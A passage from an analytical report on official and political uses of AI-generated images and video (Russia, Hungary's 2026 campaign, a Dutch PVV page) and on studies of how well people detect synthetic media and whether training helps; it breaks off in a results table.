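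The embassy may have wanted only a cheerful illustration, and it made no claim in the caption about how the picture was made. But it could have used the genuine group photograph that the summit's own account had published the day after the summit opened. Attendance at a summit is also a political signal. Brazil had sent a minister and the Emirates a crown prince, so the embassy's picture suggested a show of support from both countries that their presidents had not made in person. Euronews' *Politicians' AI-use on the rise as Russia shares fake Putin selfie* (2026) described the post as part of a growing trend among public figures and institutions, and reported researchers' view that the trend can undermine public trust.

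Satire is easier to recognise. The Russian army's television channel has broadcast a programme in which a virtual likeness of its host, Natalia Metlina, interviews generated versions of Western leaders. Worldcrunch describes an exchange in which she asks the generated Boris Johnson why England annoys the whole world, and he replies that without his country's "historic fertilizer" Europe would "dry up like bacon without marmalade". The programme is propaganda from an army at war, but viewers can hardly mistake it for a real interview with Johnson.

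### Hungary's election campaign

Fidesz, the party of Hungary's then prime minister, Viktor Orbán, used synthetic media on a much larger scale before the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026. Orbán trailed Péter Magyar of the Tisza party in most polls. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) brief that draws on the work of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, calls AI "omnipresent" in the government side's campaign. The brief found no similar volume of AI content from opposition parties, although one media outlet ran AI videos that repeated an opposition party's main message.

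An edit from October 2025 is the best evidence of an intention to deceive. It cut out a warning that footage was AI-generated, which is much less likely to happen by accident than forgetting to add a label. Magyar had been taking a life-size cardboard cutout of Orbán on stage at rallies. Balázs Németh, the spokesman for Fidesz's parliamentary group, played a clip on his daily interview programme in which generated footage showed Magyar smashing the cutout in a rage. Németh told his viewers beforehand that AI had made it. Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) found that the parliamentary group then posted an excerpt without this warning, edited so that Németh and his guest seemed to be discussing a real recording. The group's only comment was that Magyar's nerves were "wearing thin".

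Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director and no relation, also ran the Fidesz campaign. He posted a realistic AI-generated clip of a Tisza activist sending people over to Fidesz's booth. When Telex asked why he hadn't labelled it, his office sent a screenshot with a small "MI-infó" ("AI info") tag beside the date. The tag appeared in Facebook's mobile app, but people using a browser saw no AI label. Facebook marked the audio as "original", which means only that the sound did not come from another video, but a viewer could easily think somebody had recorded the conversation.

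On 28 October he went further, posting a 38-second video, with no AI label, in which Magyar seemed to say that the pension system was too generous and that some pensions should be taxed. Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint for defamation. Balázs Orbán answered on Facebook that Magyar wanted to "silence those who uncover their real intentions" (Komuves, 2025, *Hungary's opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video*). His defence was, in effect, that the video revealed what Magyar secretly planned, which anyone could say of any invented quotation. Magyar had no original recording to produce because he had never made the speech.

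Pro-government media had distorted a quotation from István Kapitány of Tisza, and another Fidesz politician, Balázs Hidvéghi, posted an AI video of Kapitány speaking the distorted version. EDMO noted that the video had a rather inconspicuous AI label. Even a large label would have told viewers only that AI made the footage, so they could still have assumed that Kapitány had said the words somewhere.

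Other posts were openly labelled as AI-generated. Gergely Gulyás, the minister who ran the Prime Minister's Office, shared a television segment with a generated clip of Magyar raging at a computer, and the words "AI-generated video" appeared in the footage itself. Early in February 2026, Viktor Orbán posted a video on his Facebook page in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, telephones Magyar and orders him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. Orbán's caption said this was "only the work of artificial intelligence" for now, but could become reality after a bad decision on 12 April, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*. The video had more than 1.5 million views, and the Commission urged Orbán not to deceive voters, according to OECD's *Hungarian PM Posts AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Prompting EU Warning* (2026).

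EDMO nevertheless describes the telephone video as unlabelled, presumably because Orbán put the disclosure in his caption rather than in the video. The National Resistance Movement, a Fidesz proxy with a founder on the party's candidate list, made the video and also advertised it on Meta's platforms. People who saw it as an advertisement would not have seen Orbán's caption.

Fidesz itself published the most notorious video, a 33-second clip on the Facebook page of its Budapest branch. A little girl weeps at a window while her father, in Hungarian uniform, kneels blindfolded on a rainy battlefield and is shot, Reuters reported. Magyar called it "soulless manipulation". Gulyás defended it as showing the reality of war, according to RBC-Ukraine. Lakmusz chose not to fact-check this video or the telephone call because it thought viewers would recognise both as AI. That seems right, though the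 brief also cites experts who warn that such scenes can move people who know they are fake.

In one of the movement's videos, a real clip was more deceptive than the generated footage. The generated footage shows Magyar and another Tisza politician, Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, breaking into a young couple's home and forcing the man into the army. Viewers could tell that this was fiction. In the real clip, Ruszin-Szendi says "we should reintroduce mandatory military service", but Fidesz's youth wing had cut off the beginning of his sentence, in which he said that Hungary's situation did not call for it.

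Party and state communication were hard to separate throughout. In September 2025 the public broadcaster's news used part of another of the movement's videos, in which a nonexistent reporter interviews a nonexistent person about a tax rise that Tisza would supposedly introduce, without indicating that AI had made it. After Magyar won the election, his government reported that Orbán's office had paid a company 4.23 billion forints (about €11 million) of public money over 44 months for photographs, videos and social media monitoring. According to AFP's *Hungary files criminal complaint over Orban's social media spending* (2026), the new government suspects mismanagement and abuse of office. The company's owner denies any abuse. The complaint, as AFP describes it, concerns the contract and its price, and nobody has shown that the money paid for AI videos. Attacking an opponent on a politician's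 Facebook page is campaigning, but if the state did pay to run the prime minister's social media, it is harder to treat his page as merely a campaign account.

### A secret page in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, a Facebook page called "We are NOT reporting Geert Wilders to the police" supported Wilders, the leader of the far-right PVV, and carried a great deal of AI-generated anti-immigrant material. Viewers did not know that politicians ran it. In October 2025 the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* and then the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that two PVV members of parliament, Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, were behind the page. It had about 500,000 unique visitors a day, according to DutchNews' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025).

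Frans Timmermans, who led the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, was a frequent target of AI-generated images. A picture posted in July 2025 showed two policemen leading him away in handcuffs. Others showed him stealing money from white people's bags to give to refugees, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025). The arrest picture received more than 800 likes and at least ten death threats. Some of the people making threats may have believed the arrest was real, but the picture could have angered them even if they knew it was fake.

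Another member of parliament had asked Boon about the page during a debate in December 2024. He denied being involved and said he would never contribute to it, according to the report of the College van onderzoek integriteit (2026), which investigates complaints about members' conduct. If the newspapers were right, Boon published deceptive pictures on the page and also deceived parliament about it.

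The page disappeared shortly after *de Volkskrant* approached the two men, who did not answer its questions. GroenLinks-PvdA went to the police. Wilders, who had earlier used the page's material on his X account, apologised to Timmermans and called the actions "inappropriate and scandalous", but announced no measures against either man.

The integrity board received sixteen complaints. It set aside the one against the other politician, who had by then left parliament, and spoke to Boon twice. He answered none of its substantive questions, and in April 2026 he wrote that he saw no basis for working further with the board's members at the time. The board finished its report in July without him. Drimble's *PVV´er Boon wilde collega-Kamerleden thuis opzoeken na klachten AI-beelden* (2026) described the inquiry as stranded, even though members of parliament are supposed to cooperate.

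### Who withdrew, who apologised and who did neither

| Post | Publisher | What the publisher disclosed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria Shi | Ukraine's foreign ministry | AI announced at launch, QR code on each video | Ministry promoted it |
| Seized drugs | Westbrook police | Nothing, then a mistaken denial | Deletion, apology, original published, AI barred from posts |
| BRICS selfie | Russian embassy in South Africa | Only a slogan in the caption | Fact-checkers exposed it |
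| Pension speech | Orbán's political director | Nothing | Opponent announced a criminal complaint, publisher defended it |
| Telephone call | Viktor Orbán's Facebook page | AI admitted in the caption | European Commission criticised it |
| Soldier's execution | Fidesz's Budapest branch | Nothing | Minister defended it |
| Timmermans pictures | Reportedly two PVV members of parliament, in secret | Nothing, and one denied any role | Page gone, party leader apologised, police complaint, stalled inquiry |

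The publisher's purpose explains these outcomes better than the realism of the picture does. The pension speech was among the most convincing of the fakes, and its publisher stood by it. The Westbrook police wanted people to know that they had taken real drugs off the street, so correcting the picture helped them. The department complained that the altered image "distracted from the message we wanted to share". Balázs Orbán wanted voters to think that Magyar would cut pensions, so withdrawing the video would have meant withdrawing the attack. The White House was in a similar position with its altered arrest photograph and responded similarly.

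It also seems easier to apologise for a fake that someone else made. Wilders apologised for a page that two colleagues reportedly ran. Boon, who had the most to explain, did not give the integrity board an account of the page.

Outside authorities had little effect. The Dutch board could not make Boon answer, and the Commission could only urge Orbán to behave better. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports that a Hungarian court ruled that claims about Tisza's supposed austerity plans were false, but a tabloid repeating them still went to every household. Newspapers and commenters had more effect. The Dutch page went offline after a reporter asked questions, and the Westbrook picture came down after Facebook users complained about the lettering.

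Fidesz lost the election, and voters' disapproval of the videos may have contributed. In a telephone survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults in late March 2026, 90% said that AI-generated or manipulated content in politics was entirely unacceptable. Krekó and colleagues think this helps explain why the videos did not prevent the party's defeat. They also point to a challenger whom voters trusted more than Orbán, a campaign about healthcare and corruption, and fatigue with government disinformation, any of which could have mattered more. Many of the people who said they disapproved must have voted for Fidesz anyway. In the same survey, 37% said that they had at some point believed manipulated content was real, and that figure leaves out anyone who still believes it. A party in a closer race could decide from these results that the videos were worth making.

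## How well people recognise synthetic media without help

Surveys like the Hungarian one cannot count the fakes that people never notice, so researchers show people a mix of genuine and synthetic material and ask which is which. In most recent tests, people do clearly better than guessing, but they typically miss a third to a half of the synthetic items and wrongly doubt at least a fifth of the genuine ones. They fail completely to detect the most convincing clips.

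### A test with public speakers

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran the test that comes closest to an official announcement. Their collection, released in September 2026, has 271 genuine clips and 2,420 synthetic ones, each showing one person speaking to a camera, in a studio interview, or at a podium or briefing. An AI model described each genuine clip in writing, and seven video generators made matching clips from the descriptions. Three of the generators, which anyone can download, also made versions that began with the genuine clip's first frame.

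Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions. The researchers did not record who took part, but estimated from the sessions' timing that there were 118 people. In each session, a volunteer judged 30 clips: ten from DF26 and ten from each of two collections of face swaps and similar manipulations. Half the clips from each source were genuine, but the volunteers did not know this proportion. The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, and volunteers could replay each one up to ten times.

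Participants correctly judged 76.0% of the genuine DF26 clips but only 52.6% of the synthetic ones. In the same sitting, they did about as well with genuine clips from the other two collections (75.5% and 72.8%) and caught far more of the fakes (74.5% and 69.8%). They found fully generated speakers much harder to detect than altered faces.

Results also varied widely between generators:

| Generator | Made from | Synthetic clips caught |
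|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 76.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | Text | 75.2% |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 58.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 52.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 47.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Genuine first frame | 46.0% |
| LTX 2.3 | Text | 45.4% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text | 42.7% |
| Wan 2.2 | Genuine first frame | 33.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | Genuine first frame | 25.2% |

Each row is based on only 96 to 132 judgments, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance. LTX 2.3, which fooled the most people, was also the fastest of the downloadable models, taking about three minutes per clip on a single data-centre chip. It did best when it started from a genuine frame, and a government press office has plenty of those showing its own leader at a podium.

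The paper does not give separate human results for official statements, and volunteers may not have seen any. The test used 200 genuine clips, which is exactly how many the collection has without its 71 official statements. The commercial services restrict such material, so the researchers made all their synthetic official statements with the downloadable models. Across all the clips tested, volunteers caught about 41% of those from the downloadable models and 65% of those from the commercial services. Part of that gap comes from the first-frame versions, which only the downloadable models made, but volunteers still caught only 47% of the clips that those models made from text. On this evidence, a forger whom the commercial services turn away can use downloadable models that are at least as convincing.

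### What "near chance" means

The volunteers called 52.6% of the synthetic clips fake but only 24% of the genuine ones, which they could not have done by guessing. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as near chance because a coin toss would catch 50%, but a coin toss would also call half of the genuine clips fake.

Psychologists combine the two rates in a discrimination index called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

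d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The index d′ assumes that every clip gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. Impressions of genuine clips form a bell curve around one level, and impressions of synthetic clips form a bell curve of the same width around a higher level. The viewer calls a clip fake when the impression passes a personal threshold. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The index is then the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. A more suspicious viewer has a lower threshold, which leads to more hits and more false alarms but doesn't change d′.

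For DF26 as a whole, z(0.526) is 0.065 and z(0.240) is −0.706, so d′ is about 0.77. For the LTX clips made from a genuine first frame, z(0.252) is −0.668 and d′ is about 0.04. If the bell-curve model holds, a viewer choosing between one genuine and one synthetic clip would correctly pick the synthetic one about 71% of the time with a d′ of 0.77, and 51% of the time with a d′ of 0.04. "Near chance" therefore describes the LTX result fairly but not the overall result.

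People shown such pairs do not always pick out one video as the fake. *SynthForensics* (2026) reports a test in which 118 raters compared two videos and said whether the first, the second, both or neither could be a fake. The detection rate was 40.2% when a synthetic video of people appeared beside genuine footage. 50% is also the wrong baseline for this figure, because the raters had four possible answers.

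### When most posts are genuine

In a quiz half of the items are usually fake, but in most feeds far fewer are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clips are synthetic and that viewers perform as they did in DF26:

| | Viewers call it fake | Viewers accept it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clips | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Genuine clips | 228 | 722 | 950 |
| All clips | 254 | 746 | 1,000 |

Only 26 of the 254 clips that viewers call fake are synthetic. That is about 10%, twice the 5% rate among all clips, so a viewer's suspicion is a good reason to check a clip. But someone who publicly calls every suspicious clip a fake will be wrong about nine times out of ten.

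A 5% share of synthetic media is realistic. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) used detection software on material from X, Bluesky and Reddit, and found that 5.9% of election-related images were deepfakes. Most of those were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. Some official accounts have posted a higher share. In May 2026, roughly one in seven posts on Trump's account was AI-generated. If the same share of clips were synthetic, about one suspicion in four would be correct. But many of Trump's AI posts are obvious cartoons, which people would catch more easily.

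Viewers who expect few fakes would probably also be less suspicious than quiz participants. Someone with the same d′ of 0.77 who wrongly doubted only 5% of genuine clips would catch about 19% of the synthetic ones. About one in six of the clips they doubted would be synthetic.

### Other tests of video

Older research was less encouraging. Shykula and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, which covered 56 papers and put people's ability to identify deepfakes near chance. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of photorealistic fake faces and describes similar results for untrained people in many of them. The 56 papers all predate the generators in DF26, so the meta-analysis is now mainly useful as history. Better results since then don't necessarily mean that people have improved, because the fakes, the tests and the participants have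 all changed.

A larger video study supports the DF26 result. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 973 American adults in November 2025. Each participant judged 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, such as someone exercising or a hurricane seen through a windscreen. Half were genuine, and the rest came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, and did about equally well with genuine and synthetic clips. Their average d′ was 0.66, after a slight adjustment to the rates because anyone who caught all nine synthetic clips would otherwise have an infinite score. That is only a little lower than the d′ for a group of technical students, although these participants were much more varied.

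Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge whether 36 silent clips were AI-generated. Participants were right 60% of the time. They called 43% of Veo 3's text-to-video clips AI, compared with 36% of genuine clips, so they could barely tell the two apart. They also mistook slightly more than half of the genuine nature footage for AI. Overall, they called fewer than half of the clips AI, which doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that people lean towards calling things synthetic.

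The easiest clips in that study, at 79%, were still pictures animated with an earlier version of LTX. A few months later, LTX 2.3 produced the hardest clips in DF26, at 25%, by the same general method. The two studies showed different subjects to different viewers, so the drop does not cleanly measure progress. But anyone who learned in 2025 that animated photographs look wrong would often have been misled by that rule in 2026.

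In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) included the sound, which matters when testing people on speeches. They had ten paid workers judge each of 96 videos from two collections. Workers wrongly doubted 22.5% of the authentic videos in both collections. They missed 54.7% of the manipulated videos in the collection with clips of about seven seconds, and 36.7% in the one with clips of almost a minute. The longer clips may have made manipulation easier to detect, but the manipulations also differed between the collections.

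Sound seems to help people spot manipulation mainly when it does not match the picture. In the longer clips, workers missed 28% of the manipulations when only the sound was altered and 23% when only the picture was, but 58% when both were. A tool that generates a face and a matching voice together removes that clue. Workers who noticed a problem in a longer clip with altered sound wrongly blamed the picture alone 72% of the time. This matters for videos like the one of Péter Magyar's invented pension speech, where most of the harm comes from the words.

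### Tests of still pictures

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 people with no forensic training on the sort of photographs submitted in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. These resemble the Westbrook police's drugs photograph more than portraits do. Participants were right 64.8% of the time. They recognised 93.0% of the pictures from the generator Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image.

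The researchers call the second figure indistinguishable from chance, a description with the same problem as "near chance" in DF26. Participants correctly identified 48.5% of synthetic images and called 35.8% of genuine photographs synthetic, which reflects a little skill, with a d′ of about 0.33. They were most suspicious of receipts, rejecting 51.3% of the genuine ones. People may have learned to distrust any picture full of text because garbled lettering was long a well-known sign of AI.

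Two tests with portraits gave very different results. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026 and found an average accuracy of 85.2%. In December 2025 Pavão reported 54%. The choice of pictures probably explains most of the gap. Pavão ran Midjourney several times for each portrait and kept the most realistic result. Kim and Kim had ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 each describe a real portrait, then generate a new one from the description, and they do not mention selecting the most realistic results. Many of their participants said they recognised the generated pictures by a painting-like look or odd texture. Their participants also had four practice rounds in which they learned the right answers.

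An official who wants a realistic fake will also choose the best of several attempts, so Pavão's result is the better guide to deliberate deception. Kim and Kim's result may be closer to what happens when an office posts the software's first output.

| Study | Material | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 85% | 14% | 2.1 |
| Soprano and colleagues | Longer videos with sound | 63% | 23% | 1.1 |
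| Shykula and colleagues | Public speakers, silent | 53% | 24% | 0.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Evidence photographs | 65% | 36% | 0.8 |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes, silent | 62% | 37% | 0.6 |
| Soprano and colleagues | Short videos with sound | 45% | 23% | 0.6 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature, silent | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Pavão | Hand-picked portraits | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |

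The d′ values in the table come from each study's overall rates, so they can differ slightly from an average of individual scores. They vary too much for a single percentage to describe how well people recognise synthetic media. Most of the studies fall between 0.5 and 1.1, which means people do better than chance but far too poorly to establish whether a particular post is genuine.

### Confidence

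People predict their own scores fairly well but overestimate how they compare with others. Before the test, Xue and colleagues' participants expected to get 61.9% right, almost exactly what they achieved. They also ranked themselves, on average, about 13 places too high in an imagined group of 100 people.

The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%, and the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% but got 82%. This is weak evidence that the least skilled viewers are the most overconfident, because the test had only 18 clips. If everyone had been equally skilled, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 11 points in the scores, and the actual figure was 14. Many people in the bottom quarter were probably average viewers who had bad luck.

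Other studies found more overconfidence. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) tested people on deepfakes with sound and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on both sets of videos. Participants in Tan and colleagues' study rated their confidence at 5.2 out of 7 on average, which the researchers converted to an 85% chance of being right. That was about 20 percentage points higher than their actual accuracy.

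People's confidence still gives some indication of their accuracy. In the same study, accuracy rose from about 30% when people rated their confidence at 2 to 82% when they were completely certain, though that still left them wrong almost one time in five. Kim and Kim also found that people who trusted their own ability did better. A strong feeling that a picture is fake therefore deserves more attention than a vague one.

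Overconfidence may also affect what people share. Xue and colleagues found that people who were too sure of their judgments were more willing to share clips they believed were genuine, and less willing to share clips they believed were AI-generated. This is only a correlation, and participants had just been asked where each clip came from, which may have made them think about its origin more than they usually would before sharing.

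### Age, politics and viewing time

Accuracy falls with age, and more steeply on phones than on computers. In Kim and Kim's test, accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional year of age on phones and 0.23 points lower on computers. Between the ages of 30 and 60, that is a difference of about 18 points on phones and 7 on computers. On phones, women in their sixties also scored 16 points below men of the same age. These numbers may not hold for the whole population, because few older people took the test on a computer and everyone chose to take part in what was presented as a game. Xue and colleagues also found that older people scored lower, but they did not rate themselves correspondingly lower.

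In their study, Republicans scored lower than Democrats but rated their own ability about as highly. However, the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, and the clips had no political content, so the result cannot show which party's supporters would be quicker to spot a fake from their own president.

Studies have found conflicting results on whether looking longer helps. Pavão found that quick answers were close to random and slower ones were more accurate. Tan and colleagues found the opposite. In their study, accuracy was 72% for the fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, and 61% for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. In DF26, correct answers took a median of 6.5 seconds and wrong ones took 8.7.

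A likely explanation is that people recognise obvious fakes at once and look longer at difficult ones without success. Slow answers would then be less accurate on average even if looking longer helped. Pavão had excluded the obvious fakes, which may have made the benefit of looking longer easier to see. Participants in all three studies chose how long to look, so none of the studies can show what would happen if people slowed down.

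### Pooling many viewers' judgments

The thousands of people who view an official post might detect a fake better together than any of them would alone. For *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) had 271 people rate silent five-second clips on a five-point scale, from "definitely computer generated" to "definitely taken by camera", and then averaged the ratings for each clip. Averaged across deepfake types, a synthetic clip had about a 93% chance of getting a more suspicious average rating than a genuine one. This figure describes the group's combined ratings, and an individual could do much worse, so it doesn't prove that humans are excellent detectors, although it is sometimes quoted as proof.

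When it had to give a verdict, the group almost never called a genuine clip fake, but it caught only 47.5% of the clips from the most advanced generators in the test. Soprano and colleagues saw the same pattern when they let the majority of ten workers decide. The majority wrongly rejected only one of the 12 authentic videos in each collection, but it missed 72% of the manipulated short clips and 44% of the longer ones. Voting cancels out random mistakes, but it doesn't help when a fake fools nearly everyone.

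A comment section can be better than a vote at identifying synthetic images because one person who spots a flaw can point it out to everyone else. The Westbrook police's critics needed only one person to notice the gibberish on the packaging.

### From the quiz to the feed

Quiz results probably overstate how often people notice fakes while scrolling, because participants know there are fakes, look at one item at a time and have nothing else to do. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) found that people's eyes move differently when they are trying to spot a fake than when they are simply watching. Hasan and colleagues found that ratings separated genuine from synthetic clips noticeably better at high resolution. A video that has passed through several apps and is watched on a small phone screen may no longer show the flaws that would give it away. Many participants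 in these tests were also young, well educated or already familiar with AI.

People might sense that something is wrong with a video without deciding that it is fake, and a real-or-fake quiz would miss that. The evidence for this is mixed. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) recorded viewers' brain activity and eye movements and found no clear difference between their responses to real and deepfake videos. But in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues showed each participant one version of an educational video about viruses, and people found it less credible when it contained deepfake artefacts. The researchers made those deepfakes in 2023 by pasting a small animated face into the picture, and newer tools leave fewer flaws to react to.

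In other ways, quizzes make the task harder than it is in real life, because researchers remove most of the clues that people use outside the laboratory. Shykula and colleagues excluded genuine videos with visible text, and Tan and colleagues disabled zooming and covered one generator's visible watermark. Participants also see strangers, whereas most voters have watched their president speak for many hours. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites research in which people sometimes outperformed software when they judged celebrities or people from familiar backgrounds.

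Quiz participants also cannot look anything up. People exposed the altered arrest photograph by comparing it with Kristi Noem's version, and the Russian embassy's selfie by checking who had attended the summit. Neither method requires skill at spotting artefacts, so someone with a d′ of zero could have used both.

### What an official name might change

None of these studies presented a picture or video as coming from a government, so they didn't test whether people would believe a synthetic clip because a president had posted it. The DF26 researchers, for example, told volunteers only that they would see short silent clips and should give their honest impression.

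The White House's name appears on both its genuine and its synthetic posts, so the name alone can make viewers more or less suspicious but cannot help them tell the two apart. Under the bell-curve model, a supporter might behave like the viewer who wrongly doubts 5% of genuine clips and catches 19% of synthetic ones. An opponent with the same d′ who doubted 60% of genuine clips would catch about 85% of synthetic ones.

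This is a guess, but researchers could test it fairly cheaply. They could record participants' politics, then show everyone the same mix of genuine and synthetic clips, with each clip attributed at random to a government, a news agency or an unknown account. If the model is right, the government's name would change how often people call clips fake but leave d′ about the same. People may also look less carefully at posts from sources they trust. In that case d′ would fall as well, and the people most inclined to believe an official would be the worst at noticing when the official's pictures were false.

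## What training teaches people to see, and how long it lasts

A few minutes of teaching helps people spot more AI-generated images. In several experiments, though, people who had taken a lesson also mistook more real photographs for fakes. The lessons focus on flaws in fully generated images, so they would have given viewers little to look for in the White House's altered arrest photograph.

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (October 2026) has the longest follow-up. Researchers taught 524 people to recognise generated faces and retested 342 of them five months later.

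### A catalogue of flaws

To decide what to teach, the researchers first collected 500 real photographs of faces and 100 faces from each of five generators. Three of these (StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD) are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In this older design, one network makes faces and a second classifies them as real or fake, which pushes the first to improve. The fourth, Stable Diffusion 3.5, is a diffusion model. The fifth is the image generator available through GPT-5 in ChatGPT in 2025. The researchers looked for visible errors and sorted them into four groups.

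| Where to look | Typical artefacts | Most common in |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Misshapen or extra teeth, hair that merges with skin, odd pupils, ears lost in hair, skin that is too smooth or strangely patterned | StyleGAN3, GRAM-HD, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| Style | A whole picture that looks too perfect | Stable Diffusion 3.5, GPT-5 |
| Background | Uneven blur around the head, meaningless or oversimplified scenery, impossible lighting | GRAM-HD, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
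| Accessories | Earrings that don't match, glasses that merge with the face, lopsided collars | The three GANs |

GPT-5's faces had the fewest errors. None of the 100 had malformed teeth, odd pupils or mismatched earrings. More than half looked too perfect, and some had very smooth hair or a plain background. A different annotator labelled each generator's pictures, so differences between annotators may explain part of the difference between generators, although one of the researchers reviewed all the labels.

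### A general lesson and a specific one

The general lesson was a five-minute video about all five generators, followed by ten practice questions. Each specific lesson was a one- to three-minute video about one generator, followed by five practice questions. Participants saw an explanation after every practice answer. The videos' advice was to start with the whole picture, then zoom in on the face and accessories.

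The researchers randomly gave 278 people the general lesson and 246 a specific one. They also assigned each person to one generator and tested that person only on its pictures. Before and after the lesson, participants judged ten single pictures as real or fake, and picked the real face in ten pairs. The single pictures are closer to what people see in a feed:

| Generator | General lesson: before | After | Specific lesson: before | After |
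|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

After the general lesson, people who judged GPT-5 pictures caught more of the synthetic faces but also rejected more of the real ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the lesson does not seem to have improved their overall accuracy.

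The general lesson lowered overall accuracy by 6.8 points when the fake faces came from Stable Diffusion 3.5. People were already catching more than 90% of these fakes, so they had little to gain, and after the lesson they mistook more real photographs for fakes. If half of the ten pictures were real, as the design implies, accuracy on the real ones would have fallen by nearly 14 points. False alarms did not rise significantly after any specific lesson.

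The study had no untrained group, so people might have improved just by practising, though other experiments make that unlikely. In one, a control group took a coffee break instead of a lesson, and its accuracy went from 68.1% to 68.3%. A more serious problem is that participants judged different pictures before and after the lesson, and the researchers do not report reversing the order of the two sets for some participants. If the second set was easier, that accounts for some of the improvement.

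This problem does not affect the comparison between the two lessons, because both groups judged the same pictures. For GPT-5, people gained 11.9 points from the specific lesson and 0.6 from the general one. The specific lesson's advantage for Stable Diffusion 3.5 was also too large to be explained by chance. For the three GANs, chance could explain the differences between the lessons.

The study gives good evidence that people learn more from a lesson about the generator whose output they will face, but viewers seldom know which generator that is. A post on an official account rarely names the software, and whoever runs the account may have copied the picture from a supporter who didn't name it either. A feed also mixes the output of many generators, whereas the study tested each participant on only one.

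Lessons about specific flaws also go out of date. The GPT-5 generator was more than a year old when the study appeared, and a company can remove a flaw from its next version without telling people trained to spot it.

### Why the newer generators were easier

People found the output of the two newest generators in the study the easiest to detect, even before any lesson. That seems to contradict DF26, in which volunteers missed nearly half of the clips from recent video generators.

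The choice of real pictures probably explains much of the difference. All the real photographs in the October study came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. StyleGAN3 was trained on the same collection, so its output resembles those portraits in framing and lighting. Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 produced more idealised portraits from written prompts. Participants could therefore do well by separating polished portraits from Flickr snapshots, even if they noticed no errors. The synthetic clips in DF26 imitated particular genuine ones, so viewers had fewer differences in style to use.

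*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap. Before training, participants caught about 90% of the faces from a diffusion model and 25% of those from a GAN. But a GAN that makes portraits cannot produce a burning oil terminal or a politician's speech, so we can learn little about what governments can publish from the pictures people find hardest in these tests.

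The "too perfect" cue could also lead people to reject real official photographs. The general lesson treats smooth skin and simple backgrounds as warning signs, but a minister's portrait often has studio lighting, retouched skin and a plain or blurred background. The study didn't test such portraits, but people who rejected more Flickr snapshots after the lesson would probably reject many official portraits too.

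### Tips, games and feedback

Training studies are hard to compare because people's starting accuracy varies so much. *Is this real?* (2026) lists studies in which average accuracy on deepfake videos ranged from 58% to 89%. Comparing trained and untrained people within the same experiment is safer.

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five kinds of lesson on 1,200 American adults in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. One group got no lesson. A second read five short tips about impossible anatomy, an overly perfect look, broken objects or lettering, wrong shadows and reflections, and implausible scenes. A third read the same tips, each illustrated with a flawed picture. A fourth played a timed game in which they earned points by clicking on flaws. A fifth judged ten pictures and learned after each whether they were right. The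 last group read a paragraph about how image generators work.

Everyone then judged ten synthetic pictures and five real photographs of varied scenes. Half of the synthetic ones had gone viral. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 600 new people. The d′ values here come from each group's average rates:

| Lesson | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Hit rate, repeat | False-alarm rate, repeat | d′, repeat |
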